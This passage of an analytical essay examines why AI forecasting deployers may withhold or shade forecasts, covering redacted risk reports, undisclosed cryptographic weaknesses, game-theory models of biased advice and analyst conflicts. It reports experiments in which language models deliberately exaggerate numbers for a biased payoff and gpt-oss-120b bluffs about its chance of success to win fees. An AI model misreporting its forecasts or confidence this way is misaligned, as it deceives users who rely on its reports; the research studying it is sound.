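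The case against the redactions is stronger because an earlier public document had left out how close Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up from AI was to a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. It thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but a reader who knew only that the number was below two might have guessed 1.5.

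In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The committee's chair replied on the day of the refusal (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason doesn't answer this argument well. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but a parliamentary committee is not a competitor, and METR's staff had already seen the evidence.

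METR had the right to mention the redactions, so readers knew that the evidence existed, which silence often conceals. They still could not tell what to infer from its absence. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Signs of faster progress might please investors but alarm regulators, and readers could not tell from the redactions which concern mattered more to the company.

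Readers had to rely on METR's conclusion instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the assessment led many people to expect major AI advances sooner. METR thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgment more than they ideally would. A speed-up factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised the team, and outsiders cannot check how much the hidden evidence supports the middle of that range.

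### Cryptographic weaknesses without details

In the second case, publishing is more directly dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer US encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

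The argument for silence is that describing an attack can help attackers at once, while users need time to switch to other encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years, and now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. Anthropic has published attacks when the risk was lower. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. This makes it more plausible that the details missing in December were left out because of the danger rather than a general habit of secrecy.

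But users who don't know what is broken can't easily decide what to replace first, and the official warnings did not help. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two US government notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat. In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the week's conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on 5 December and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. It relies on a type of mathematics that the companies had neither cleared nor named as affected, so knowing whether it was affected had an obvious private value.

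Others may also discover the withheld methods on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that laboratories outside the United States do research too, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that is right, withholding the methods gives people time to replace the affected systems but does little to protect anyone who waits.

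Unlike a forecast, a cryptographic attack can sometimes be verified immediately. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a researcher with a full attack can share the code so anyone can check that it recovers secret keys. Attacks that only speed up code-breaking are harder to check. Even a computer-verified proof has to state the problem correctly, and checking that often takes an expert. A company with a full attack could therefore convince a small group of trusted experts without publishing anything. A company with a 70% forecast could show the same experts its method and record, but it couldn't prove that the 70% figure was right.

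The cryptography case also shows why a partial answer can reveal too much. Suppose people worry about ten algorithms and one is broken. If the companies truthfully cleared each safe algorithm when asked, their refusal to discuss the tenth would identify it, which is unraveling applied to a list. They can prevent this by refusing to discuss any of the ten, though this would worry people who use the nine safe ones. The companies' silence about Bitcoin is therefore weak evidence either way.

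### Deciding what to withhold before knowing the answer

Some forecasts, like some cryptographic attacks, could be dangerous to publish. A forecast that a particular attack has a 70% chance of cutting off a city's electricity would warn the grid operator, but it could also encourage someone to try the attack. The deployer therefore has good reason to send it only to the operator. Staying ahead of competitors is a weaker reason to withhold a forecast, because it benefits the deployer but leaves readers worse off. In either case, withholding the forecast is easier to justify if someone outside the company has seen it and can object.

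Withholding a forecast can still reveal it. If the deployer publishes reassuring forecasts about electricity grids and withholds alarming ones, an attacker can take a missing forecast as a sign that a grid is vulnerable. It would be safer to decide by topic before running the system and withhold every forecast about attacks on grids, so that readers learn nothing about the number from its absence.

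That rule is hard to keep because operators with good forecasts want them published, which is also why silence can give a bad forecast away. An operator whose grid gets a 2% forecast, for example, may ask the deployer to make an exception. If the deployer agrees, people will start to wonder whether every grid without a published forecast got a worse one.

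## How an interested forecaster shades its probabilities

A deployer with an outside stake can also publish a false forecast, which readers cannot easily detect. Economists call messages *cheap talk* when the sender loses nothing by sending them and the recipient cannot verify them. In the standard model, a forecaster cannot systematically fool readers who know its motive, but they do not learn much from its forecasts either.

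### How much a biased forecaster can say

That model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). To apply it to forecasting, suppose a firm's system estimates the probability *p* that a river will flood a city. The city council initially thinks *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After reading the firm's report, it forms a belief *a* and prepares accordingly. The council's loss is (*a* − *p*)², so it wants its belief to match the forecast. The firm gets more blame for a missed flood than for a false alarm, so it wants the council to believe *p* + *b*, and its loss is (*a* − *p* − *b*)². Both sides know the bias, *b*.

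Suppose *b* is 0.08. If the council took reports literally, a firm with a 50% forecast would report 58%. If the council anticipated this and subtracted 8 points, the firm would report 66%, the council would subtract 16, and so on, until exact numbers lost their meaning. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the firm in effect reports only which of several ranges *p* falls in. Ranges can stay informative because claiming the next one up would often exaggerate by more than the firm wants.

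The firm's incentives determine where the ranges begin and end. Say one range runs from *r* to *s* and the next from *s* to *t*. The council's best guess after each report is the midpoint of that range. A firm whose forecast is exactly *s* must be indifferent between the two reports, so the belief it wants, *s* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

*s* + *b* = ½ × [(*r* + *s*)/2 + (*s* + *t*)/2]

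Rearranging gives:

*t* − *s* = (*s* − *r*) + 4*b*

Each range is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has length *ℓ*, their lengths add up to *Nℓ* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *ℓ* has to be positive, 2*bN*(*N* − 1) must be less than 1. The largest *N* that satisfies this is:

*N* = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up to a whole number

With a bias of 0.08, the firm can report one of three ranges: 0 to 1.3%, 1.3% to 34.7%, or 34.7% to 100%. The council then believes the probability is about 0.7%, 18% or 67%, respectively. A firm with a 30% forecast would like the council to believe 38%. Truthfully reporting the middle range leaves the council 20 points below that, while reporting the top range would put it 29 points above, so the firm tells the truth. A firm with a 50% forecast truthfully reports the top range, and the council believes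 67%.

The council's average squared error is 0.0263, compared with zero if it knew *p* and 0.0833 if it heard nothing. Its expected Brier score is also 0.0263 worse than if it knew *p*, a larger gap than the 0.017 between superforecasters and the best AI models earlier in 2026. The lowest range barely reduces the error, which would be 0.0272 with only two ranges, divided at 34%.

The firm also loses from its vagueness. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that, in this version of the model, both sides want the council to have as little uncertainty as possible. The firm's average loss is 0.0327, but it would be only 0.0064 if the council could learn the exact forecast. The council overestimates some risks and underestimates others, but its beliefs average 50%, the same as the forecasts, so the vagueness doesn't systematically exaggerate the risk.

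Even this much communication is not guaranteed. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel 2007) points out that there is always an equilibrium in which the reader ignores every message and the sender has no reason to make them informative. Crawford and Sobel thought people would naturally settle on the most informative equilibrium, since both sides prefer it.

Using equal categories doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose the firm may report only which quarter of the scale *p* falls in, and the council believes it. A firm with a 20% forecast wants the council to believe 28%. That is closer to the middle of the second quarter (37.5%) than to the middle of the first (12.5%), so the firm reports the second quarter. When the bias is upward, high categories have to be wider than low ones for the firm to report honestly.

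A bias of 0.01 allows seven ranges and a bias of 0.12 allows two. At 0.25 or above, the forecaster can convey nothing. A deployer that wants the highest possible price for its contracts, like the one selling drug contracts in the previous section, cannot convey anything either, because it would send whichever message produced the highest price, regardless of its forecast.

### When a false report has a cost

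In practice, a false report often has drawbacks for whoever makes it. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models these as a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The penalty might come from audits, the effort of falsifying records or a dislike of lying, and he notes that paying stock analysts for accuracy has a similar effect. In his worked example, the penalty is *k* times the squared gap between the report and the truth.

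The firm still exaggerates, but now the council can usually work out the real forecast. Suppose the firm always adds *d* to its forecast and the council always subtracts it. Reporting slightly more would raise the council's belief by the same amount, which is worth 2*b* to the firm per unit of increase and costs it 2*kd*. The firm has no reason to change its report when these are equal, so *d* = *b*/*k*. (Exaggeration is smaller for forecasts near zero.)

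With *b* at 0.08 and *k* at 1, a firm with a 50% forecast reports 58%, and the council correctly infers 50%. The firm is penalized for exaggerating even though the council isn't misled. It still exaggerates because the council would interpret an honest report of 50% as a forecast of 42%.

This decoding fails at the top of the scale, where firms have no room to exaggerate. By Kartik's formulas, every firm with a forecast above about 89% reports 100%, so the council can infer only that these forecasts average about 94%. If *k* is 0.25, a firm with a 50% forecast reports 79%, and every firm with a forecast above about 69% reports 100%. Even then, the council's average squared error is only 0.0025, about a tenth of what it was under cheap talk. A modest cost of lying can therefore make reports much more informative if readers know how much to subtract.

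### Choosing a release policy in advance

The flood firm decides what to say after seeing its forecast, whereas the sender in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) commits to a rule for what to reveal before learning the facts. The paper's main example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, and must by law report the result in full. The investigation incriminates 60% of defendants, and because half of them are guilty, the judge convicts them all. If the investigation always found the truth, the judge would convict only 30%.

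A deployer could do something similar with a release policy. Suppose it earns a commission whenever investors buy a contract at 60 cents, and its forecasts are equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. It commits to announcing "buy" whenever the forecast is above 20%. Those forecasts average 60%, so investors are willing to buy, which they do 80% of the time. If the deployer published every exact forecast, investors would buy only 40% of the time. The investors know the rule and draw the right conclusion from it, but they gain nothing from the announcement on average, because they pay 60 cents for contracts worth an average of 60 cents.

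Without a binding rule, the deployer would announce "buy" even when its forecast was 10%. Investors would then value the contract at 50 cents after any announcement, and nobody would buy.

A deployer's stake determines whether it would commit to a vague policy or an exact one. The flood firm would commit to publishing every forecast exactly, because that would cut its average loss from 0.0327 to 0.0064. A deployer that earns a commission on sales has a reason to blur forecasts around the point where customers decide to buy.

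Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of real commitments include the prosecutor's legal duty to disclose evidence, rating agencies' fixed scoring procedures and the public registration of medical trials. They show that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as one who communicates in any other way. In the commission example, no scheme could get investors who reason correctly to buy more than 80% of the time. A deployer could program its release rule into software, but readers would still have to trust that nobody was overriding the rule or discarding unwelcome runs before the rule was applied.

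### Eight language models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested how language models behave in the Crawford–Sobel game. They gave each model a number between 0 and 1 and asked it for one short message to a reader. They told the model that the reader wanted to match the number, while the model wanted the reader to choose a number higher by a bias *b*. They used five values of *b* and three main prompts. The first prompt only described the game, the second told the model to maximize its own payoff, and the third said that accurate and honest communication was important.

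The researchers planned 12,000 calls to four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B). They then added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and extra tests, bringing the total to 39,569 calls. Instead of a live reader, they used a statistical decoder that learned how each model's messages corresponded to the true numbers.

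The table compares how much the messages revealed with the most the theory allows in equilibrium. A score of 1 means the message identifies which twentieth of the scale the number falls in, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The averages exclude Llama, which broke the format rules in 16.4% of its calls.

| Bias | Most ranges possible in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
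|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models' reports became less informative as the bias grew, but were always far more informative than the theory predicts. The models usually added the bias to the true number, so that 0.50 became 0.58 when the bias was 0.08. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. A decoder that has learned the pattern can subtract the bias and recover the true number.

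Telling the models to be honest barely changed how much they revealed. It also cannot have stopped them from exaggerating, at least at a bias of 0.01. About a third of the reports came from the honesty prompt, so the 99.5% figure would have been impossible if those reports had usually been truthful.

People also reveal more than the theory predicts, so the gap between the AI models' behavior and the equilibrium is not peculiar to AI. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) found that human senders' messages were more informative than the best equilibrium allows, and that receivers relied on them more than the theory predicts.

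Hasani Balyani and colleagues then tested whether the models could play the equilibrium when told how many ranges it had. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly stated one of the equilibrium ranges in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%, and the four older models almost never did.

The reasoning models may have worked out the ranges, or they may have remembered a textbook formula. To investigate, the researchers gave a false hint, with two more ranges than any equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint and stated one of the true equilibrium ranges in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did this more than 2% of the time. GPT-5.5 tended to use the false number and send labels such as "Interval 9", so its success with the correct hint is weak evidence that it understood the game.

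The correct hint increased the models' losses in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, because the decoder had already learned to undo their exaggeration. With such a decoder, a precise message gives the sender a loss of only *b*², and a vague one increases that loss by adding uncertainty. The experiment therefore doesn't show what these models would do if vagueness reduced their losses.

The first analysis of the hint experiment was badly wrong because the decoder took the first number in each message and put all of them on one scale. It treated the 7 in "Interval 7" and the 0.51 in "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as the same kind of quantity. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the exact equilibrium ranges in 80% of its messages, but the decoder found only two ranges and an information score of 0.170. A corrected decoder that handled each format separately found six ranges and a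 score of 0.540. The researchers also searched the messages directly for the correct ranges, without a decoder. Auditors who use software to interpret a forecasting system's reports could make the same mistake and take a clear message for an evasive one.

### Readers who do not know the bias

The high information scores are weak evidence of honesty, because they measure what a reader could recover after learning each model's habits. The decoder learned those habits from messages paired with the true numbers. Someone reading real forecasts can only compare them with whether each event happened, and might need around 100 resolved forecasts to distinguish an 8-point exaggeration from luck.

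Until then, a reader who takes the report literally believes exactly what the sender wants. Kartik makes the related point that the best report to send credulous readers is the number the sender wants them to believe. Adding the bias was therefore the best possible strategy against a trusting reader, though a poor one against the decoder. A trusting reader is misled whether the models assumed such a reader or just combined the two numbers in the prompt, and the experiment cannot show which they did.

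This trusting reader is more accurate on average than the council in the cheap-talk equilibrium. With a bias of 0.08, the reader's squared error is 0.0064 and the council's is 0.0263. But the reader's errors all go in the same direction, and a deployer can profit from that. If the deployer's system reports 58% for an event with a true probability of 50% and buyers believe it, the deployer can sell 1,000 contracts for $80 more than they are worth.

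A more careful reader may suspect a bias without being sure. Suppose the reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be honest or to add 12 points. If it reports 62%, its actual estimate could be 62% or 50%, so the reader takes the average, 56%. That is 6 points too low if the forecaster is honest and 6 points too high if it is biased. An honest forecaster that wants readers to believe 62% therefore also has a reason to exaggerate.

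Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, show that any uncertainty about an analyst's incentives makes full disclosure impossible. Under some conditions, an analyst whose interests match the investor's can credibly report bad news but never good news, presumably because a biased analyst would also claim good news. For the same reason, readers who suspect a deployer wants a high price should give more weight to its low forecasts than its high ones.

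Requiring forecasters to disclose their stakes would protect readers who take reports literally, but it can leave more sophisticated readers worse off. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find many cases in which both the expert and the person receiving advice do better when the expert's bias stays hidden, because a strongly biased expert can then communicate more precisely. In the flood example, the council would ignore the firm's reports entirely if it knew the firm's bias was 0.25, but it would have some reason to listen if it thought the bias might be much smaller.

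## Whether a track record keeps a forecaster honest

A deployer that lies about its forecasts risks losing the people who pay for them. In the 40-cent example, a deployer whose system forecasts 70% can expect to make $300 by quietly buying 1,000 contracts. If it first publishes a forecast of 30% and readers believe it, the price falls to 30 cents. The contracts then cost $300 and have an expected value of $700, so the lie raises the expected profit to $400.

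If the honest forecast of 70% is right, the event happens 70% of the time, and the published forecast of 30% then looks poor. The other 30% of the time, the event doesn't happen and the lie improves the deployer's record. Suppose customers leave after every such miss. The lie earns the deployer $100 and has a 70% chance of driving them away, so it is profitable unless their leaving would lose the deployer more than $143 of future income, or about 18 sales at FutureSearch's price of $8. But events with an honest 30% forecast also happen 30% of the time, so customers who left after every miss would soon have no forecasters left to use. If a miss drives them away only one time in ten, the lie is profitable unless the income at risk exceeds $1,429.

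The gain from lying grows with the size of the trade, while the business the forecaster risks losing stays the same. On 100,000 contracts, the lie adds $10,000 if enough people will sell at 30 cents. The deterrent is also weaker when the outcome is far off. Nobody will know until 2040 whether the forecast that Alexander bought about respiratory infections was good. At 10% interest, a loss of $1,000 in 2040 matters less than a loss of $300 today.

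### Building credibility and spending it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies an adviser whose motives the reader doesn't know. The adviser may be a friend who wants what the reader wants, or an enemy who gains by misleading the reader. An enemy has reason to give accurate advice for a while, because that is how a friend would behave, and then to lie when enough is at stake. If the reader always discovers the lie, the enemy can do this only once.

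By this logic, a deployer with $10,000 of future subscriptions to lose would stay honest on small trades, however many it made. It would lie if it could buy more than 100,000 contracts in one trade, because lying would save it 10 cents on each. A record of honest forecasts on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence about what a deployer will do when it has an unusually large position.

Lies about probabilities are harder to detect because honest forecasters are often wrong too. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to people with imperfect private information, such as company insiders and market gurus. The public cannot reliably tell their lies from honest mistakes, so insiders and gurus can manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone becoming certain of it.

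Suppose a deployer publishes 100 forecasts of 30%. Ninety match its system's actual forecasts, but for the other ten the system forecast 70%. If the system is calibrated, about 34 of the 100 events will happen, instead of 30. An honest forecaster's count would typically vary by four or five through luck, so readers couldn't distinguish the extra four from chance. They would need more than 500 of these forecasts before the excess reached twice the typical variation, and by then the deployer would have lied about 50 times.

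A record of forecasts is far more useful alongside a record of trades. Readers who knew which ten contracts the deployer had bought would see that about seven of those ten events happened. An honest forecaster who gave each event 30% would see seven or more happen only about 1% of the time. Benabou and Laroque go further and conclude that insiders' trading may need to be restricted where their honesty is hard to verify.

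Concern for reputation can also make an unbiased forecaster lie. Suppose a company with no stake in a drug forecasts a 70% chance that regulators will approve it. Readers who suspect a hidden stake will take a high number as a sign of one, so the company may publish 50% to keep their trust for later forecasts. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that an adviser who cares enough about seeming unbiased conveys no information, even if she wants exactly what the reader wants. In the repeated version of his model, she cares about her reputation only because she wants people to follow her good advice later.

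### Staying with the crowd

A forecaster who has nothing to trade and no favored outcome may still want to look skilled. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that this desire can lead managers to copy each other's investments and ignore their own information.

The same thing can happen with forecasts. Suppose half of all forecasters are skilled, but nobody knows which half, including the forecasters. A skilled forecaster's research points to the right answer 90% of the time and an unskilled one's 50% of the time, so a random forecaster's research is right 70% of the time. Everyone initially gives an event a 60% chance. Anna's research points to "yes", and she announces "yes". Ben's research points to "no", which cancels out Anna's finding, so he still thinks the chance is 60%.

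Suppose clients assume that Ben's announcement matches his research. They will then raise their estimate of the chance that he is skilled from 50% to 64% if he turns out to be right, and cut it to 17% if he is wrong. Their estimate would average 36% if he announced "no" and 45% if he announced "yes", so Ben says "yes". The next forecaster learns nothing from Ben's answer and faces the same choice, so ten forecasters who agree may be passing on only one forecaster's research.

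Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding also required skilled people to make similar mistakes, so that disagreeing with someone would itself suggest a lack of skill. In a comment on their article, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding in this kind of model requires similar mistakes only in a special case, here a starting probability of exactly 50%. But shared mistakes do make herding stronger, and good forecasting systems that use the same language models and read the same news probably share many.

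An honest AI forecasting system should often end up near the market price, because the price contains real information. But a forecast may also stay close to the price because the deployer prefers being wrong along with everyone else to being wrong alone. The published number looks the same in both cases.

Forecasters who publish numbers can shift their forecasts partway toward the consensus. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004), each forecaster combines the consensus with private research. Suppose the consensus is that a company's sales will grow by 2%, and a forecaster's equally reliable research points to 6%. The honest forecast is 4%.

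Clients who see a forecast of 4% can work out that the research pointed to 6%. The forecaster expects growth of about 4%, so it expects its research to look 2 points too high. It would seem more skilled if clients thought its research had pointed to 4%. An honest forecaster whose research pointed to 4% would publish 3%, so this one publishes 3%. In general, if an honest forecaster gives its research a weight of *w*, one that wants to impress trusting clients gives it *w*².

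Clients who understood this would correct for it, and the forecaster would then want to shade its forecasts further. As with cheap talk, the forecaster cannot credibly communicate an exact number. In one equilibrium, it reveals only whether its research pointed to growth above or below the general expectation. If the standard deviation of the general expectation is 4 points, clients then expect growth of either 4.3% or −0.3%.

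The problem would disappear if clients promised in advance to judge the forecaster only by how close the published number was to the outcome, because 4% would then be the forecaster's best answer. But a client deciding whom to hire next year would be tempted to break that promise, since the research behind a forecast is a better guide to skill than the forecast alone.

### Standing out from it

A forecaster that knows it is good has a reason to exaggerate. Better research justifies a forecast further from the consensus, so making a bold forecast is a way to claim skill. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that forecasters lean toward caution when they don't know their own ability and toward exaggeration when they know it well. An AI company that has tested its system on thousands of past questions probably knows the system's ability much better than its customers do, so exaggeration is the more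 likely problem.

Publicity has the same effect. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) assume that all forecasters have the same information and know the true probabilities. In their model, regular customers follow accuracy closely, but occasional customers go to whoever did best last time. If a hundred firms all predict the most likely outcome, none of them stands out when it happens. A firm that predicts a less likely outcome will usually be wrong, but when it is right, it shares the attention with fewer rivals.

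When firms care only about publicity, their predictions spread out until the share of firms predicting each outcome matches its true probability. If growth of 3% has a 20% chance and growth of 5% has a 5% chance, about 20 of the 100 firms predict 3% and five predict 5%. On average, each firm then gets the same share of the attention. All the firms believe the same thing, though a reader might take the spread for disagreement. Prize contests create a similar incentive. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version, the forecaster with the 4% estimate would publish about 4.5%.

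In an earlier version of the paper, Bennett, Geoum and Laster predicted that forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity would stray furthest from the consensus. In twenty years of American growth forecasts, many forecasters regularly departed from the consensus even though it beat almost all of them, and the size of their departures varied between industries as the model predicted. More recent estimates in the presentation *Biased surveys* suggest that forecasters' honest beliefs are 30% to 100% less dispersed than the forecasts they post, where 100% would mean they don't disagree at all. These estimates depend on having the right model of why forecasters misreport.

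### Choosing a forecaster from its record

Customers also use track records to choose between forecasters, who can adapt their reports to whatever test the customers use. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, imagine a politician who follows a forecaster through one election campaign and then decides whether to hire him for the next. The forecaster receives a series of clues about the result, and these are more reliable if he is good. He wants the job whether he is good or not.

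If the politician could see the clues herself, she would look for consistency as well as accuracy, because a good forecaster's clues mostly point the same way. But she sees only what he reports, and anyone can report consistent clues. Deb and colleagues prove that the best rule that doesn't involve chance is to pick one date, ask the forecaster then who will win, and hire him if he is right.

To judge a forecaster's skill, it's better not to wait until the end of the campaign. Suppose each clue about the actual result is right 80% of the time for a good forecaster and 60% for a poor one. With one clue, their predictions are right 80% and 60% of the time. The gap is widest with five clues, when they are right 94% and 68% of the time. With 101 clues, the poor forecaster is right 98% of the time and the good one practically always, so a correct prediction reveals little about skill.

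A customer choosing a forecasting system should therefore give little credit for correct calls made just before the outcome, or for a smooth series of updates. The exact rule of relying on one prediction applies less well to AI systems, because the model covers a single event with two possible outcomes, whereas an AI system can answer thousands of questions. Hiring rules that include some randomness can also do better when the campaign is long.

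### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model reputations for honesty and skill together, then use a language model as the forecaster. A user has one task in each of two rounds. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay an AI agent that may fail. The agent knows whether its chance of success is 85% (an easy task) or 15% (a hard one), and it reports one of those two numbers.

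In the experiment, success is worth 1.00 to the user, her own effort costs 0.50, and the agent charges a fee of 0.10 even when it fails. She should therefore hire the agent only if its chance of success is above 60%. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how often it gets easy tasks. She updates her opinion after each report and result, but she sees a result only if she hires the agent.

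Honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in this game, for much the same reason that Benabou and Laroque's insiders escape detection. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after an 85% report to bad luck. The agent could then bluff on a hard task and earn the fee without harming its reputation.

How much the agent bluffs depends on how secure that reputation is. If the user would rehire it even after a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task by reporting 85%. If the agent would lose the next fee after one failure, each bluff has an 85% chance of losing it that fee, so it bluffs every time only if it values the first fee at least 85% as much as the second. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. It never stops completely, because a user who expected no bluffs would start forgiving failures again. The agents with the most secure reputations therefore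 bluff the most, which makes trust a poor safeguard here.

An agent may also understate its chances of success, because if the user turns it down, she never sees it fail. But reporting 15% on an easy task benefits the agent only if she considers a low report at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one, which requires her to believe that most agents are dishonest. Even then, the agent also overstates its chances on some of its hard tasks.

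### What the language model did

Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, as the agent. They told it the true chance of success, so any false report was deliberate. They varied how much the user trusted the agent's honesty and ability, and how much the first round counted. They collected 3,999 valid answers.

The model reported 85% on 56% of the hard tasks and on 98% of the easy ones. In situations where it should always bluff according to the theory, it bluffed on about 72% of hard tasks. It seems to have held back because it underestimated the payoff, not because it was reluctant to lie. When the user was certain to hire the agent after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. It also expected less than half of the second fee when that fee was guaranteed. When its own estimates made one report more profitable than the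 other, it chose that report 95% of the time, so a model that understood users better might lie more.

The researchers then used real multiple-choice mathematics questions and let the model judge its own chances. They asked each question once normally and once as part of the game.

| | Asked normally | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 72.6% | 66.5% |
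| Extra confidence on correct answers, compared with wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct answers when stated confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 points, but most of the increase came from lower accuracy rather than higher stated confidence. The researchers could not establish why accuracy fell, so the doubling does not reliably measure strategic exaggeration. The drop in the third row is better evidence because it shows that the model's confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the game, the model reported exactly 100% confidence 56% of the time.

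Arghal and colleagues also calculated that a user who believed the reports in the first experiment would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. About 71% of that loss is information that the reports no longer contain, which she could not recover even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed. The remaining 29% comes from her trusting the reports too much. The models that added a fixed bias to every number in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment did less lasting damage, because a reader could learn to subtract the bias. In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, easy and hard tasks often get the same report, so the user can't tell them apart.

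If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would be better off with no agent unless at least 64% of agents were of the more able type. Even if all of them were, she would still lose 36% of the potential gains.

These results come from one model, which the researchers had described as "strategic" and told to maximize its payoff. They show how the model behaves when given that goal, but not how often it would adopt the goal unprompted. With other wordings of the prompt, the model bluffed on up to 86% of hard tasks, and the user's loss rose to as much as 85%.

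The agent was also reporting confidence in its own work, not in outside events, and it earned a fee for being hired, not a trading profit. That makes it more like a company selling forecasts for $8 each than one buying contracts. But a forecasting company is easier to check than this agent, at least on the forecasts it makes public, because an election produces a result whether or not anyone bought the forecast. When a user turns the agent down, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded.

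## What financial analysts did under the same incentives

Investment banks employ analysts to forecast companies' earnings and tell investors which shares to buy. The same banks earn fees from underwriting, or managing companies' sales of new shares, and a company is unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst has just told investors to sell its shares. Analysts therefore have a reason other than accuracy to rate companies favorably. Their ratings and the later share prices are on record, so economists can measure how much this incentive affects the ratings.

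The pressure on analysts was sometimes explicit. In 1992, The Wall Street Journal quoted an internal Morgan Stanley memo proposing a firm-wide policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) cites the memo and reports that analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times those of other analysts. But analysts also had reason to be accurate, because their pay depended partly on an annual poll in which money managers ranked them on criteria including stock picking and earnings estimates.

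### Recommending a client's shares

Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They compared "buy" recommendations from the bank that led each share sale with those from other brokerages. The returns below are averages, measured against shares in companies of similar size.

| | Lead underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" recommendations | 112 | 102 |
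| Return in the 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Return in the three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Return over the following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The gap after a year was 18 percentage points, or about 15 after adjusting for the company's size, its industry and the timing of the recommendation. Underwriters also tended to recommend shares that had been falling, as one would expect if they were trying to support the price. Investors seem to have discounted the underwriters' advice slightly at first, but not nearly enough, and the difference in the three-day returns could be chance.

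Michaely and Womack compared each of 14 large banks with itself to check whether the banks that did the most underwriting had worse analysts. At 12 of them, recommendations of other banks' clients did better than recommendations of the bank's own clients. If the underwriting relationship made no difference, 12 or more of the 14 banks would show this pattern less than 1% of the time.

### Deliberate bias or sincere optimism

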